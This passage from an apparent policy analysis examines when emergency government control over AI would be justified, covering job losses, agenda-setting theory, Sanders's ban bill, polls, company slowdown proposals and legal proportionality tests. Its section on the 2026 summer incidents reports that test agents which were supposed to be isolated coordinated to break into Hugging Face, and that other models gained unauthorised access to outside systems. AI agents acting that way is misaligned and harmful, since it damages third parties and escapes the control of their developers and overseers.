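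Even this scenario is gradual. Flight gave the unemployment rate as 4.28 per cent in February 2026. To reach 10.2 per cent by June 2028, it would have to rise by about 0.2 percentage points a month, which is roughly the smallest monthly change the government's survey can reliably detect. The first obvious moment to declare an emergency would come when banks and credit funds were in trouble, and by then the crisis would be financial.

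### Responses, by what they control

| Response | What the government would control | Does it need an emergency? |
|---|---|---|
| Income support | Public spending | Only to act quickly after a sudden shock |
| Taxes on AI firms | Part of their profits | No |
| Public stakes in AI firms | Part of their ownership | No |
| Limits on automated dismissal | Employers' decisions to dismiss people | Possibly, for a short freeze |
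| Data-centre moratorium | New compute | No |
| Limits on deployment | Uses of existing models | Rarely |
| Halt to frontier training | Future models | Not on the evidence about jobs so far |

Income support has a large advantage over the other measures because officials can pay an unemployed worker without knowing whether AI caused the job loss. Since 1970, US federal law has provided for automatic extra weeks of benefits in states where unemployment is high and rising. But the standard test requires the current unemployment rate among insured workers to be at least 20 per cent above its average for the same period in the previous two years. If the rate rose from 5 to 5.5 and then 6 per cent in successive years, it would be only about 14 per cent above that average, and that test would not trigger the extra weeks.

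Unemployment insurance also generally requires a record of past work, so a graduate who never found a first job usually cannot claim it. The Stanford data suggest that AI may affect these young people first. Ramzanali proposes wider unemployment insurance, an end to work requirements and a "digital Works Progress Administration", named after the New Deal agency that hired millions of unemployed people. He designed these measures for an investment crash, but public jobs would suit new graduates better than benefits that depend on an earlier salary.

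Taxes and public stakes would share the income from AI without slowing AI down. The best-known plan, from Sanders, would pay people $1,000 a year from a government stake. Paying all of the roughly 340 million people in the US would cost $340 billion a year. A fund that paid out 4 per cent of its value annually would need to hold $8.5 trillion to cover that, more than twice Nvidia's market value in late November. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982, including $1,000 in 2025, but it has fewer than a million people.

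The $1,000 payment would also replace very little lost income, since average private-sector pay in November was about $1,310 a week. Gioino notes that a 2025 report from Sanders's office warned that AI could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs. If anything like that happened, a fund of this size would supplement a much larger programme. Either way, Congress would have to create the fund, and it has time to do so by ordinary legislation.

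"Automated dismissal" can mean that software decides whom to fire, or that people are fired because a machine can do their work. An EU directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, covers the first kind for people who work through apps by requiring a human to make the decision. That protects workers from unfair decisions, but a manager can still replace a whole department with machines. Governments can restrict that too. In March 2020 Italy banned most dismissals for economic reasons and kept the ban for more than a year, while the state paid much of the wages of idle workers.

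A freeze on dismissals like Italy's suits a temporary shock. If the work never comes back, employers or the state would have to keep paying people who are no longer needed. A freeze would also not help people who were never hired, and it might make it harder for them to find work, because companies hesitate to hire staff they cannot dismiss.

A data-centre moratorium would limit future compute. State and local governments can already refuse or delay new sites under ordinary planning law. If Flight is right that scarce chips and electricity hold back automation, a moratorium could protect some office jobs by keeping AI expensive. But the benefit would take years to appear, and construction workers would lose jobs immediately.

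Limits on deployment address the cause of the losses most directly. A legislature could require a qualified person to approve insurance claims, or forbid AI from replacing teachers in classrooms. Illinois already bars AI from providing therapy on its own. Regulators can write such rules for one occupation at a time and relax them if they prove too costly. But the rules would be hard to enforce in ordinary offices, because an inspector cannot easily tell whether an accountant used a model or works fast. Companies in other states and countries could also offer the same service more cheaply.

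### Would halting training save jobs?

Sanders cites the possible loss of millions of jobs as one reason for the pause in his Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. But a halt to frontier training would leave every existing model in use. Suppose current models could do the work of 6 million people, and employers had replaced 1 million of them. If training stopped tomorrow, the other 5 million jobs would still be at risk as more companies learned to use existing models.

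A halt might even speed up those losses at first. Developers use the same kinds of chips to train new models and to run existing ones. If training stopped, they would probably sell the freed capacity to customers, and the price of using current models could fall. To protect the 5 million, the government would have to limit deployment as well.

The better argument for a halt is that the next model may be able to do a worker's new job before the worker has finished retraining for it. If capabilities stopped improving for several years, colleges and workers could plan around what AI can already do, and governments could see how many jobs existing models replace. That would be a reason for Congress to consider a pause through ordinary legislation, but it does not explain why a president should order one overnight.

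## When does a crisis produce political support for drastic action?

A crisis is most likely to produce drastic action when a workable proposal already exists and the people in power want to use it. Fear alone is seldom enough. After AI agents from leading developers broke into other organisations' computers in the summer of 2026, the federal government made a voluntary agreement, largely because President Trump opposed anything stronger.

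### Kingdon's three streams

The political scientist John Kingdon studied why officials in Washington take up some subjects and ignore others, conducting 247 interviews over four years with people who worked on health and transport policy. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he concluded that three "streams" run largely independently.

The problem stream contains the conditions that people think government should address. Officials notice them through statistics, sudden events and complaints about existing programmes. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals, often for years before anyone in power is interested. A proposal survives if it looks practical, fits the values of other specialists and does not cost too much. The politics stream consists of the public mood, pressure from organised groups, and changes in who holds office.

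Major change becomes likely when the three come together, which Kingdon called a policy window. Windows close quickly, so someone must already have a proposal and connect it to the current problem. Kingdon called people who do this policy entrepreneurs, and noticed that they often have a solution before they have a problem. Supporters of public transport, for example, presented it first as a cure for traffic jams, later for pollution, and then as a way to save energy.

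Kingdon's account is easier to apply afterwards than in advance, because once a law has passed, anyone can say that a policy window was open. But it gives forecasters three separate things to check, and an alarming event is only one of them.

### Birkland's focusing events

Thomas Birkland studied focusing events in *After Disaster* (1997) and in a 1998 article, *Focusing events, mobilization, and agenda setting*. He defined them as sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm. The harm is concentrated in one place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of it at about the same time. The timing matters because officials and companies have little chance to settle on a reassuring explanation before their critics hear the news.

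Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that how much attention Congress paid depended partly on who was organised to use the event. Earthquake scientists and engineers pressed for better preparation after a big earthquake, but no comparable group did so after hurricanes. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989 broke a deadlock in Congress that went back to the 1970s. Draft legislation already existed, but the Oil Pollution Act still did not become law until August 1990.

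### War, crash and slow job loss

A sudden war would probably create political support for drastic action within days. The problem would be obvious, the public would tend to rally behind the president, and the proposals would already exist as statutes, most of which favour mobilising control. People who wanted to restrain AI would need an equally well-prepared plan and an argument for not waiting until after the war.

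A market crash also meets most of Birkland's conditions, but it would draw attention to banks, lenders and pensions. Members of Congress would turn to rescue proposals, as they did in 2008. A limit on AI training would pass only if somebody had attached it to a rescue bill in advance.

Job losses spread over several years would not be a focusing event, because there would be no single day on which everyone learned of the harm, and the people affected would be scattered across employers and states. On Kingdon's account, the problem would have to show up in statistics, and the present figures leave a lot of room for argument about AI's part in them. A policy window might instead open through an election. One very large employer could also create a focusing event by dismissing tens of thousands of people on one day and naming AI as the reason.

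Both theories explain why politicians pay attention to a subject. They say much less about how drastic the response will be.

### Chatham House on crises and AI

The London think tank Chatham House applied this kind of reasoning to AI in March 2026. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that rivalry between the United States and China, weak institutions and the power of private companies make binding international rules nearly impossible at present. They think a crisis could change that if governments prepare for it, and they examine three past crises.

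| Crisis | Response | What lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis of 2007–08 | Central banks and finance ministries used emergency powers and coordinated with each other | Stricter capital rules for banks and a new Financial Stability Board |
| WannaCry ransomware attack, 2017 | Experts in companies and government shared information informally | More centralised handling of cyber crises in Britain, but little new international governance |
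| COVID-19 pandemic | Countries mostly improvised their own measures | Little or no durable international system |

WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. An independent researcher stopped it from spreading by buying a domain name. COVID-19 killed at least 7 million people by official counts, so the size of a disaster evidently does not determine how much governments change afterwards.

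Wilkinson and colleagues find that four factors matter. The first is framing, meaning whether people see an incident as an isolated failure or a shared threat. The second is whether somebody has authority that others recognise, as the central banks did in 2008. The third is whether pathways such as legal mandates and international forums already exist, because crises speed up their use but rarely create them. The fourth is whether enough of the important players have an incentive to keep the change in place once the panic is over. The response to Covid-19 lacked most of these factors. Governments argued about where the virus came from, many people distrusted the experts, and countries competed for vaccines.

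The study's advice to draft agreements before they are needed is probably its most useful part, and it puts Kingdon's policy stream into practice. For example, negotiators had a full text for phasing down a group of greenhouse gases years before governments were ready to adopt it in 2016.

The evidence for the four factors is thin. Three cases cannot show which factors are necessary, and the study uses the factors to explain the same cases it drew them from. A better test would include crises in which all four were present and governments still did nothing. Legitimacy and aligned incentives are also hard to measure until after a response has succeeded. WannaCry is a doubtful success because states had already worked out norms for behaviour in cyberspace by 2015, two years before the attack. The study acknowledges that it is not a comprehensive audit, that crises do not guarantee good governance,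 and that the climate crisis has produced only inadequate commitments.

It also addresses a different question from the one a president would face, because a lasting international agreement needs the cooperation of rival countries, while an emergency order needs only one government. A war with China would make a treaty on AI very hard to reach, but it would make a priority order much easier to issue.

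### The summer incidents and the White House Accord

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research group METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI later acknowledged that its system had also reached four other services, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, and Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company.

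These incidents came close to Birkland's definition because they were sudden and unusual and suggested that something much worse could happen. But the known damage was to computer systems, so there were no grieving families or ruined towns to keep the story in the news. The companies also learned most of the details first and could describe them in their own terms. Meta, for instance, blamed a badly configured test, which implies that better testing would solve the problem. Senator Bernie Sanders said instead that the companies were losing control of their technology, which is a reason to stop building it.

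On 29 September Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it. A few days later he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

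The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company that dismissed its auditor would face no fine, but it might fear losing federal contracts or export licences, because the administration has used both as leverage in other disputes.

As of early December 2026, no binding federal emergency measure has followed, mainly because Trump did not want one. On the day of the accord he vowed never to "stifle" AI, and he had already said that existing laws gave him enough power. His earlier policy was also voluntary. In June he signed an order creating a process through which developers could choose to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

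Congress could have acted without waiting for the president, though he could have vetoed the result. In September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up bills on AI oversight. But the Republican majority had not united around even modest rules (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026), and the midterm elections were weeks away. The accord probably also made delay easier, because members could cite it as action already taken.

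California officials were reacting to the same incidents as federal officials and had similar proposals to choose from, but Governor Newsom wanted to act, and his administration recommended a shutdown power. This suggests that politics held back the federal response more than a lack of alarm or ideas did.

Another possible focusing event came in November, when outages disrupted banks, air travel, email and an internal communications system at the National Security Agency. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reported that Trump said he was not worried and that his administration said the outages were not major coordinated cyberattacks. Members of Congress asked Trump to bring back a Biden-era board that reviewed serious cyber incidents. Support for a measure aimed at AI is hard to build without an accepted account of the cause, much as arguments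 over the origin of COVID-19 hindered cooperation.

### Sanders's declaration and his bill

In a Senate speech on 2 December, Sanders cited those outages and called AI "a national emergency". He said they might be the beginning of catastrophic breakdowns in finance, healthcare, transport and other services, and he was even more afraid that AI could escape human control. He told people who thought him alarmist that he would "rather be safe than sorry".

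The speech had no legal effect, because a senator cannot declare a national emergency, and no vote followed. Its purpose was to build support for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced on 23 September.

Sanders closely fits Kingdon's description of a policy entrepreneur. In March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a federal halt to new AI data centres. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) presented the halt as a way to give democracy time to catch up. Since then he has linked slowing AI to escaped agents, lost jobs and failing computer networks. His critics can fairly ask whether one remedy suits all of those problems, since a pause on training might make future agents less dangerous but would not repair a bank's computers.

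Besides pausing advanced development, the bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. Developers would need approval from a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence before deploying an advanced system. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", or forced dissolution. The bill would commit the United States to seeking a ban in other countries through agreements and export controls.

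The reach of Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill depends on how it defines superintelligence. An early summary from his office covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, including systems that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor might have argued that this described models already on sale. According to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Sanders's press release introducing the bill used a narrower test, under which a system must exceed human performance across most domains or be capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Even under that test, a developer could not safely start a training run without knowing who decides whether a system meets it, and how they measure this.

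The pause has no fixed end date. A department's rules would end it, and the president would choose that department's head. A president who disliked the pause could therefore try to end it early by approving weak rules.

Gioino reports that the bill has not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Unfinished bills die when a Congress ends, so Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January. Democrats will then control both chambers and decide which bills get a vote and which executives have to testify. Sanders is due to chair the committee on health, education, labour and pensions, where he will be able to hold hearings on AI and jobs, but the Commerce Committee may again decide whether his bill advances.

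The bill is still unlikely to become law in 2027. The election has changed what Kingdon calls the politics stream, but most legislation still needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto whatever passed. Democrats are not united behind the bill. Its supporters come mainly from the party's progressive wing, including Michigan's senator-elect, Abdul El-Sayed, who has backed similar proposals (Curi, 2026, *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*). A narrower bill with a Republican sponsor, such as the AI Kill Switch Act, has better prospects.

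An AI disaster with many deaths could change Trump's mind, or persuade enough Republicans to override him. Congress would then probably turn to whichever bill already had hearings and detailed text. This gives Sanders a good reason to keep pressing a bill that cannot pass yet.

### Polls and the vote on data centres

Many Americans are worried about AI. In a Politico poll that Giella cites, about two in three said there was at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In a Gallup poll, 70 per cent opposed building AI data centres in their area, and nearly half of all respondents were strongly opposed. Giella does not give the full wording or sample size of either poll, so small differences in the numbers should not carry much weight.

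Two older surveys measured views on policy more directly. In spring 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, asked 3,128 adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed development, and developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose faster development. That autumn the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 adults, of whom 64 per cent said developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. An advocacy group's poll deserves some caution. Both surveys came before the incidents of 2026, so those incidents did not create the support for limits.

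In the midterm elections of November 2026, voters approved 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres. Sanders called the result "an unmistakable message" to Congress. The votes show strong opposition to data centres, but measures like these tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised, so the results don't represent the whole country. People also vote for them for many reasons, such as electricity bills, water use, noise and the loss of farmland. Someone who votes to keep a data centre out of their county may not object to the AI models trained there.

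None of these polls or votes was about whether the president should be able to halt a training run, take custody of model weights or put the army's orders ahead of other customers'. Someone who fears superintelligence might not trust Trump, or any president, with those powers. People can also support a goal but dislike how a government pursues it. Most Americans disapproved of the wartime seizure of Montgomery Ward, for example.

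Pollsters could measure support for emergency control better by asking about a specific measure, including who would order it, how long it would last and what drawback it would have. For example, they could ask whether, after an AI system disables a power grid, the president should be able to stop the training of all large AI models for 90 days, even if Chinese companies continued. Without answers to such questions, the evidence supports the claim that most Americans want stricter rules for AI but does not show that they want emergency control.

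### What the companies proposed

On 30 November the heads of two leading developers published proposals to limit their own technology. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. But he thinks developers need to slow down enough to proceed safely. He proposed legislation based on five principles:

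- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- evaluators embedded inside companies
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people
- pacing the frontier of AI

Amodei notes that the White House Accord recommends steps similar to the embedded evaluators, and that Anthropic has already begun working with some evaluators. The speed limit is the most unusual idea. A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a stronger one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). To slow frontier development, the law could cap the computing power companies use to improve AI, or forbid them to train and deploy models above a certain level of ability without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers safeguards tied to ability, with a public authority setting the levels,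 according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* ("OpenAI and Anthropic propose slowing the development of AI").

Anthropic will delay training its next model for at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that smaller research projects would continue (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026).

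Hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published their own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*. They call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards, starting with the ability to monitor what its models are doing.

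OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes comparisons difficult. A regulator would need a common test before it could enforce such a threshold.

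Neither proposal is a request for emergency control. Amodei wants Congress to pass permanent rules that let the government block an unsafe model. Casar replied to him, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." Altman and Brockman do not explain what the government should do or what would happen to a company that broke the standards.

The proposals may still make restraint politically easier, since legislators can no longer assume that every developer will fight it. But the companies have their own interests. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to get rules that would protect it from competitors. Slower progress could also save developers money, because each new model costs more to train than the last. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down, and he has had more success with the White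 House lately than Amodei.

Trump has been sceptical of a slowdown since Amodei first called for one in September. Trump said then that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. His opposition matters even to companies willing to restrain themselves, because a joint slowdown could breach antitrust law. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether one would be legal. A statute could settle the question, but Trump could veto it.

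## Which conditions make emergency measures easier to justify?

A president can have statutory authority and voters' support and still lack a good reason to act. Human rights law has the most fully developed tests of whether a reason is good enough. These tests were meant for emergencies in which a state suspends people's rights, but most apply just as well to an order that stops a training run.

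### The tests in human rights law

The UN General Assembly's *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), a treaty in force since 1976, lets a state derogate from (temporarily set aside) some of its duties. Article 4 allows this only in a public emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". The state must officially proclaim the emergency and go no further than the situation strictly requires. The UN Economic and Social Council's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985), written by legal experts, explains what these phrases mean. Although the principles are not a treaty, they turn Article 4 into conditions that an outsider can check.

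**Severity.** The danger must affect the whole population and at least part of the country's territory. It must also threaten people's physical safety, the country's independence or territory, or the basic working of the institutions that protect rights. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) allows governments to suspend rights obligations during an armed conflict only if the conflict threatens the life of the nation. By that standard, the 2026 war with Iran gave the US government a weak reason for emergency measures at home.

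**Imminence.** The danger must already exist or be about to arrive. Officials may not act "merely because of an apprehension of potential danger".

Emergency measures must be **necessary**, which means the government has to prove that ordinary measures are inadequate. If engineers could make a rogue model safe by disconnecting it from the internet, officials could not justify closing the whole data centre.

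**Proportionality** means that the harshness, length and geographic reach of a measure must match the danger. The UN Human Rights Committee adds that each measure needs its own justification, so a real emergency does not excuse everything a government does during it.

**Limited duration.** The state must end the measure as soon as the emergency allows, restore rights in full and compensate people who suffered injustice. The European Court of Human Rights has been more lenient about time. Its *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023), which covers a very similar clause, notes that an emergency can last for many years, as it did in Northern Ireland.

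Britain's Civil Contingencies Act contains tests much like these. But the Covenant would seldom decide a dispute between a government and an AI company. It protects people, not companies, and does not include a right to property, so a government could halt a training run without derogating from it. A ban on publishing AI research would restrict freedom of expression, but the Covenant already allows some limits on that right for national security. The United States ratified the treaty on terms that keep American courts from enforcing it directly, and China has never ratified it. The Covenant is useful here as a standard for judging a government's reasons.

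Even where the rules bind, judges rarely deny that an emergency exists. The European Court of Human Rights gives governments wide latitude because they are closer to events. But in 1969 a European human rights commission rejected the emergency claimed by the Greek colonels who had seized power two years earlier, and in 2021 the court found that Armenia had not shown that protests after an election threatened the life of the nation. If a government made a plausible claim about the danger from AI, judges would probably accept it and turn to whether the measure fitted that danger.

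### Three conditions that AI adds

The first additional condition is evidence about AI's role. A government that wants to restrain AI should show that AI is contributing to the harm. AI may have had nothing to do with causing a war, so a government that wants to mobilise AI for one should instead show that it needs the AI it is demanding and cannot get it from a willing supplier.

The measure must also be likely to reduce the harm. Governments under pressure often do whatever is available. If attackers are already running a stolen model on servers abroad, stopping its developer from training a new one might look decisive but do nothing to stop the attack.

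Finally, an emergency measure is easier to justify if the government can undo it should it turn out to be wrong. A developer can restart a paused training run from its last saved copy, but a research team that has scattered to other employers is much harder to put back together, and copying model weights can't be undone. When the evidence is poor, officials should accept a somewhat less effective measure if they can reverse it.

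Emergency measures may also be harder to justify when the government helped cause the emergency. In the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), Hungary argued that "necessity" had allowed it to abandon its share of a dam project on the Danube. The judges considered whether Hungary faced a "grave and imminent peril", whether abandoning the works was the "only means" of avoiding it, and whether Hungary had helped cause the situation. A government that had urged its AI developers to race and then declared the race an emergency would have trouble with that last point. But the public would be in just as much danger, so the government's share of the blame is a better reason to compensate the companies than to do nothing.

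### A simple cost test

Proportionality is easier to discuss with numbers. Let p be the chance of the harm if the government does nothing, L the loss if the harm happens, and e the share of the risk that a measure removes. The measure is worth its cost C when:

p × L × e > C

Suppose a one-month pause in frontier training would cost $20 billion and halve the risk of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion.

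- If the chance of the disaster is 1 per cent, the pause is worth 0.01 × $10 trillion × 0.5 = $50 billion, so it passes.
- If the chance is 0.2 per cent, the pause is worth $10 billion, so it fails.

The break-even point in this example is 0.4 per cent. The decision would therefore be different at 0.2 per cent than at 1 per cent, but no one can currently measure the chance of an AI disaster precisely enough to tell the two apart.

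The figure for e is as doubtful as the figure for p. A month's pause removes half the risk only if somebody uses the month, for example to repair the power grid's software or finish testing the model. If everyone simply waits and the disaster comes a month later, the only benefit is the delay. At an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, delaying a $10 trillion loss by a month is worth about $42 billion. If the chance of that loss is 1 per cent, the pause is worth only about $0.4 billion, far below its cost.

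A measure can also pass the test and still be unnecessary. Suppose officials could isolate the one suspect model for $1 billion and remove 45 per cent of the risk. At a 1 per cent chance of disaster, that reduction would be worth $45 billion. The full pause would cost $19 billion more and add only $5 billion of protection. Officials therefore have to compare a measure with its alternatives as well as with doing nothing.

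### What the test leaves out

The sum treats all losses as money and adds them together. It ignores who bears them and whether the government may impose them. If L were large enough, imprisoning every researcher who knows how to build a dangerous model might pass, which is a good reason to decide, before calculating anything, what the government must never do.

Disagreement about p creates another problem. Suppose one expert puts the chance of the $10 trillion disaster at 0.1 per cent, which makes the pause worth $5 billion, and another puts it at 5 per cent, which makes it worth $250 billion. If officials average the two values, they get about $128 billion, and the pause passes easily. The more alarmed expert has in effect decided the question, even though officials gave both the same weight.

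Very large losses have a similar effect. If L is $1,000 trillion, perhaps because the disaster could end civilisation, the pause passes at any chance above 0.004 per cent. Almost any measure then looks worthwhile, but so might rejecting it, since someone can usually imagine a disaster that the measure would cause. The imminence condition helps because it requires evidence that a particular danger is near.

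Officials might also abuse the power to order a pause, by punishing a critic, helping a friend's company or keeping the pause going after the danger has passed. Suppose the power brings a 1 per cent chance of misuse that would do $4 trillion of damage. That adds $40 billion to the expected cost, for a total of $60 billion, so a pause with an expected benefit of $50 billion is no longer justified. These figures are as uncertain as the others, but leaving abuse out would mean assuming it costs nothing.

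### Why courts ask different questions

American judges use a similar calculation in negligence cases. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand weighed the cost of a precaution against the chance of an accident multiplied by the damage. But he was deciding who should pay for a sunken barge, and nobody doubted that its owner was allowed to take precautions. A court reviewing a government's order to a company first asks whether the government had the power to give it.

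Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that agencies would need new legislation from Congress to require approval for frontier models, however large the benefits. If the government classified AI research and barred its publication, a court would presume the ban unconstitutional. To overcome that presumption, the government would have to show a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. A danger ten years away could fail this test even if it scored very high on the cost test.

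The legal standard depends on what the government restricts. Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They also expect courts to accept a licensing system for releasing models more readily than a ban on publishing research. So if a paper and a set of weights were equally dangerous, officials would probably find it easier to justify restricting the weights.

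A legislature deciding which emergency powers to create can reasonably start from costs and benefits. But a judge reviewing an order at short notice knows much less about AI than the officials who issued it, and is better placed to check whether they followed the law and considered milder options than to weigh the order's costs and benefits.

### The three triggers compared

The ratings below are judgements about a typical crisis of each kind, based on the relevant laws, precedents and evidence. For mobilising control, "AI's role" means evidence that the government needs the AI in question.

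**Mobilising control**

| Condition | Major war | Financial collapse | Mass job loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Strong if the country's survival is at risk, weak in a distant war | Weak unless payments or basic services fail | Weak unless basic institutions fail |
| Imminence | Strong: an attack is near or under way | Strong: a company can run out of cash in days | Weak: losses build up over months or years |
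| Necessity | Mixed: willing suppliers may be enough | Mixed: a private buyer may keep services running | Weak: the government can pay for help without directing AI companies |
| Proportionality | Strong for priority orders, weak for seizing a company | Strong for keeping one vital service open, weak for rescuing shareholders | Weak: companies would bear heavy orders for an unclear gain |
| Limited duration | Mixed: it can end with the war, but wars can last years | Strong if it ends with a sale or a repaid loan | Weak: automation has no end date |
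| AI's role | Strong for intelligence and cyber defence | Strong only where hospitals or banks depend on the company | Weak: workers need income more than they need AI |
| Effectiveness | Strong for existing models, uncertain for new ones | Strong for continuity of service, weak against the crash itself | Weak: more AI could speed up the losses |
| Reversibility | Strong for priority orders, weak once agencies hold the weights | Mixed: the state can sell its shares but may not want to | Mixed: jobs may not return after faster automation |

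**Restraining control**

| Condition | Major war | Financial collapse | Mass job loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Strong if a model could provoke an attack or disable vital systems | Weak: falling share prices do not endanger lives | Mixed: grave only if basic institutions start to fail |
| Imminence | Mixed: the fighting may be close and the danger from AI distant | Weak unless a failing company is about to sell a dangerous model | Weak: there is usually time to legislate |
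| Necessity | Mixed: isolating one model may be enough | Weak: a crash cancels training runs by itself | Weak: income support and ordinary laws are available |
| Proportionality | Mixed: a halt could also weaken the country's defences | Strong for blocking one sale, weak for halting an industry | Mixed for a short freeze on dismissals, weak for a halt to training |
| Limited duration | Weak: the rivalry may outlast the war | Strong if it covers only a sale or a loan | Weak: the cause does not go away |
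| AI's role | Weak in most wars, strong if a model prompted the attack | Mixed: the industry's debts may be to blame, but its models are not | Strong by definition, though hard to prove from statistics |
| Effectiveness | Weak unless the enemy stops too | Weak: a halt repays no debts | Mixed: limits on use may help, but a training halt leaves existing models at work |
| Reversibility | Mixed: training can restart, but a lost lead may not return | Mixed: a developer's staff may leave for good | Strong for rules that regulators can relax |

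Mobilising control is easiest to justify in war, and the case is strongest for the mildest measure, the priority order. The case is weaker for taking control of a company or its model weights, because those measures are harder to undo and the government can usually get the same help through contracts.

Financial collapse supports narrow measures. A government might have good reason to keep a hospital's AI supplier running for six months, or to stop a bankrupt developer from selling a model that can break into power grids. Neither reason would justify controlling the rest of the industry. The Siracusa Principles rule out suspending human rights obligations for economic difficulties alone, so a government citing a crash or high unemployment would have to show that something more basic was breaking down.

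Job loss gives the weakest grounds for mobilising control. The grounds for restraining control are somewhat stronger, because AI causes the harm and regulators can relax their rules. They still fall short on imminence, necessity and duration, mostly because the harm is slow. This is not a reason to do little for displaced workers. A legislature can tax AI companies or restrict automated dismissals without showing that the nation's life is at risk, and it has time to find the majority it needs.

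None of the three triggers makes a strong case for restraining control on every condition in the table. The best justification would be the danger of a model itself, whatever else was happening in the world. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did too little damage to threaten the life of a nation. If similar agents were shutting down a region's hospitals, an order to switch them off would meet nearly every condition.

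### When crises combine

Crises may overlap. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and that the memory and lithography machines they depend on also come from a few suppliers. A war around Taiwan could therefore quickly cause a financial crisis.

Once chips stopped arriving, companies that had borrowed to build data centres would have nothing to put in them, and some would miss loan payments. Chipmakers would lose sales, their shares would fall, and lenders would hesitate to fund anyone connected with AI. Employers short of money would then cut staff, and some would use the AI models they already had to cover the work. Companies that owned working chips might do well, because scarcity would raise the price of computing as long as customers could afford it.

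A government in this position would have more power than in any single crisis, because the war would give it legal authority over industry and the crash would leave developers needing its money. That makes it especially important to justify each measure separately, as the UN Human Rights Committee requires. A president could cite the blockade to justify using a data centre's chips for air defence, but not to justify a rule about layoffs or a demand for shares in a developer that had enough cash.

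Measures aimed at one crisis can also make another worse. A developer might earn $4 billion a month from its customers and have costs of $3.5 billion. If the army takes half of its compute and pays $1 billion a month for it, the developer's income falls to $3 billion and it loses $500 million a month. That order, though reasonable on its own, could leave the developer needing a rescue within a year. Officials could avoid this by paying the market price, which would probably be higher in a chip shortage.

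Restraint becomes harder to justify in a combined crisis that includes a war, even though the chip shortage would make it cheaper. If missing chips had already cancelled half of all training in the invented example, a pause would cost $10 billion instead of $20 billion. If the chance of disaster also halved, from 1 to 0.5 per cent, the pause would be worth $25 billion, which is still more than its cost. But if it also exposed the country to $40 billion of extra military risk, the total cost would be $50 billion, twice what the pause is worth. Barnett thinks that job losses could increase public support for restraint, but that fighting between the United States and China would make it infeasible to negotiate a joint limit and would push both to build more advanced AI.

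The crises would probably end at different times. If markets recovered while the war went on, the government would no longer have a reason to keep its emergency powers over failing companies.

### Should governments wait until the danger is clear?

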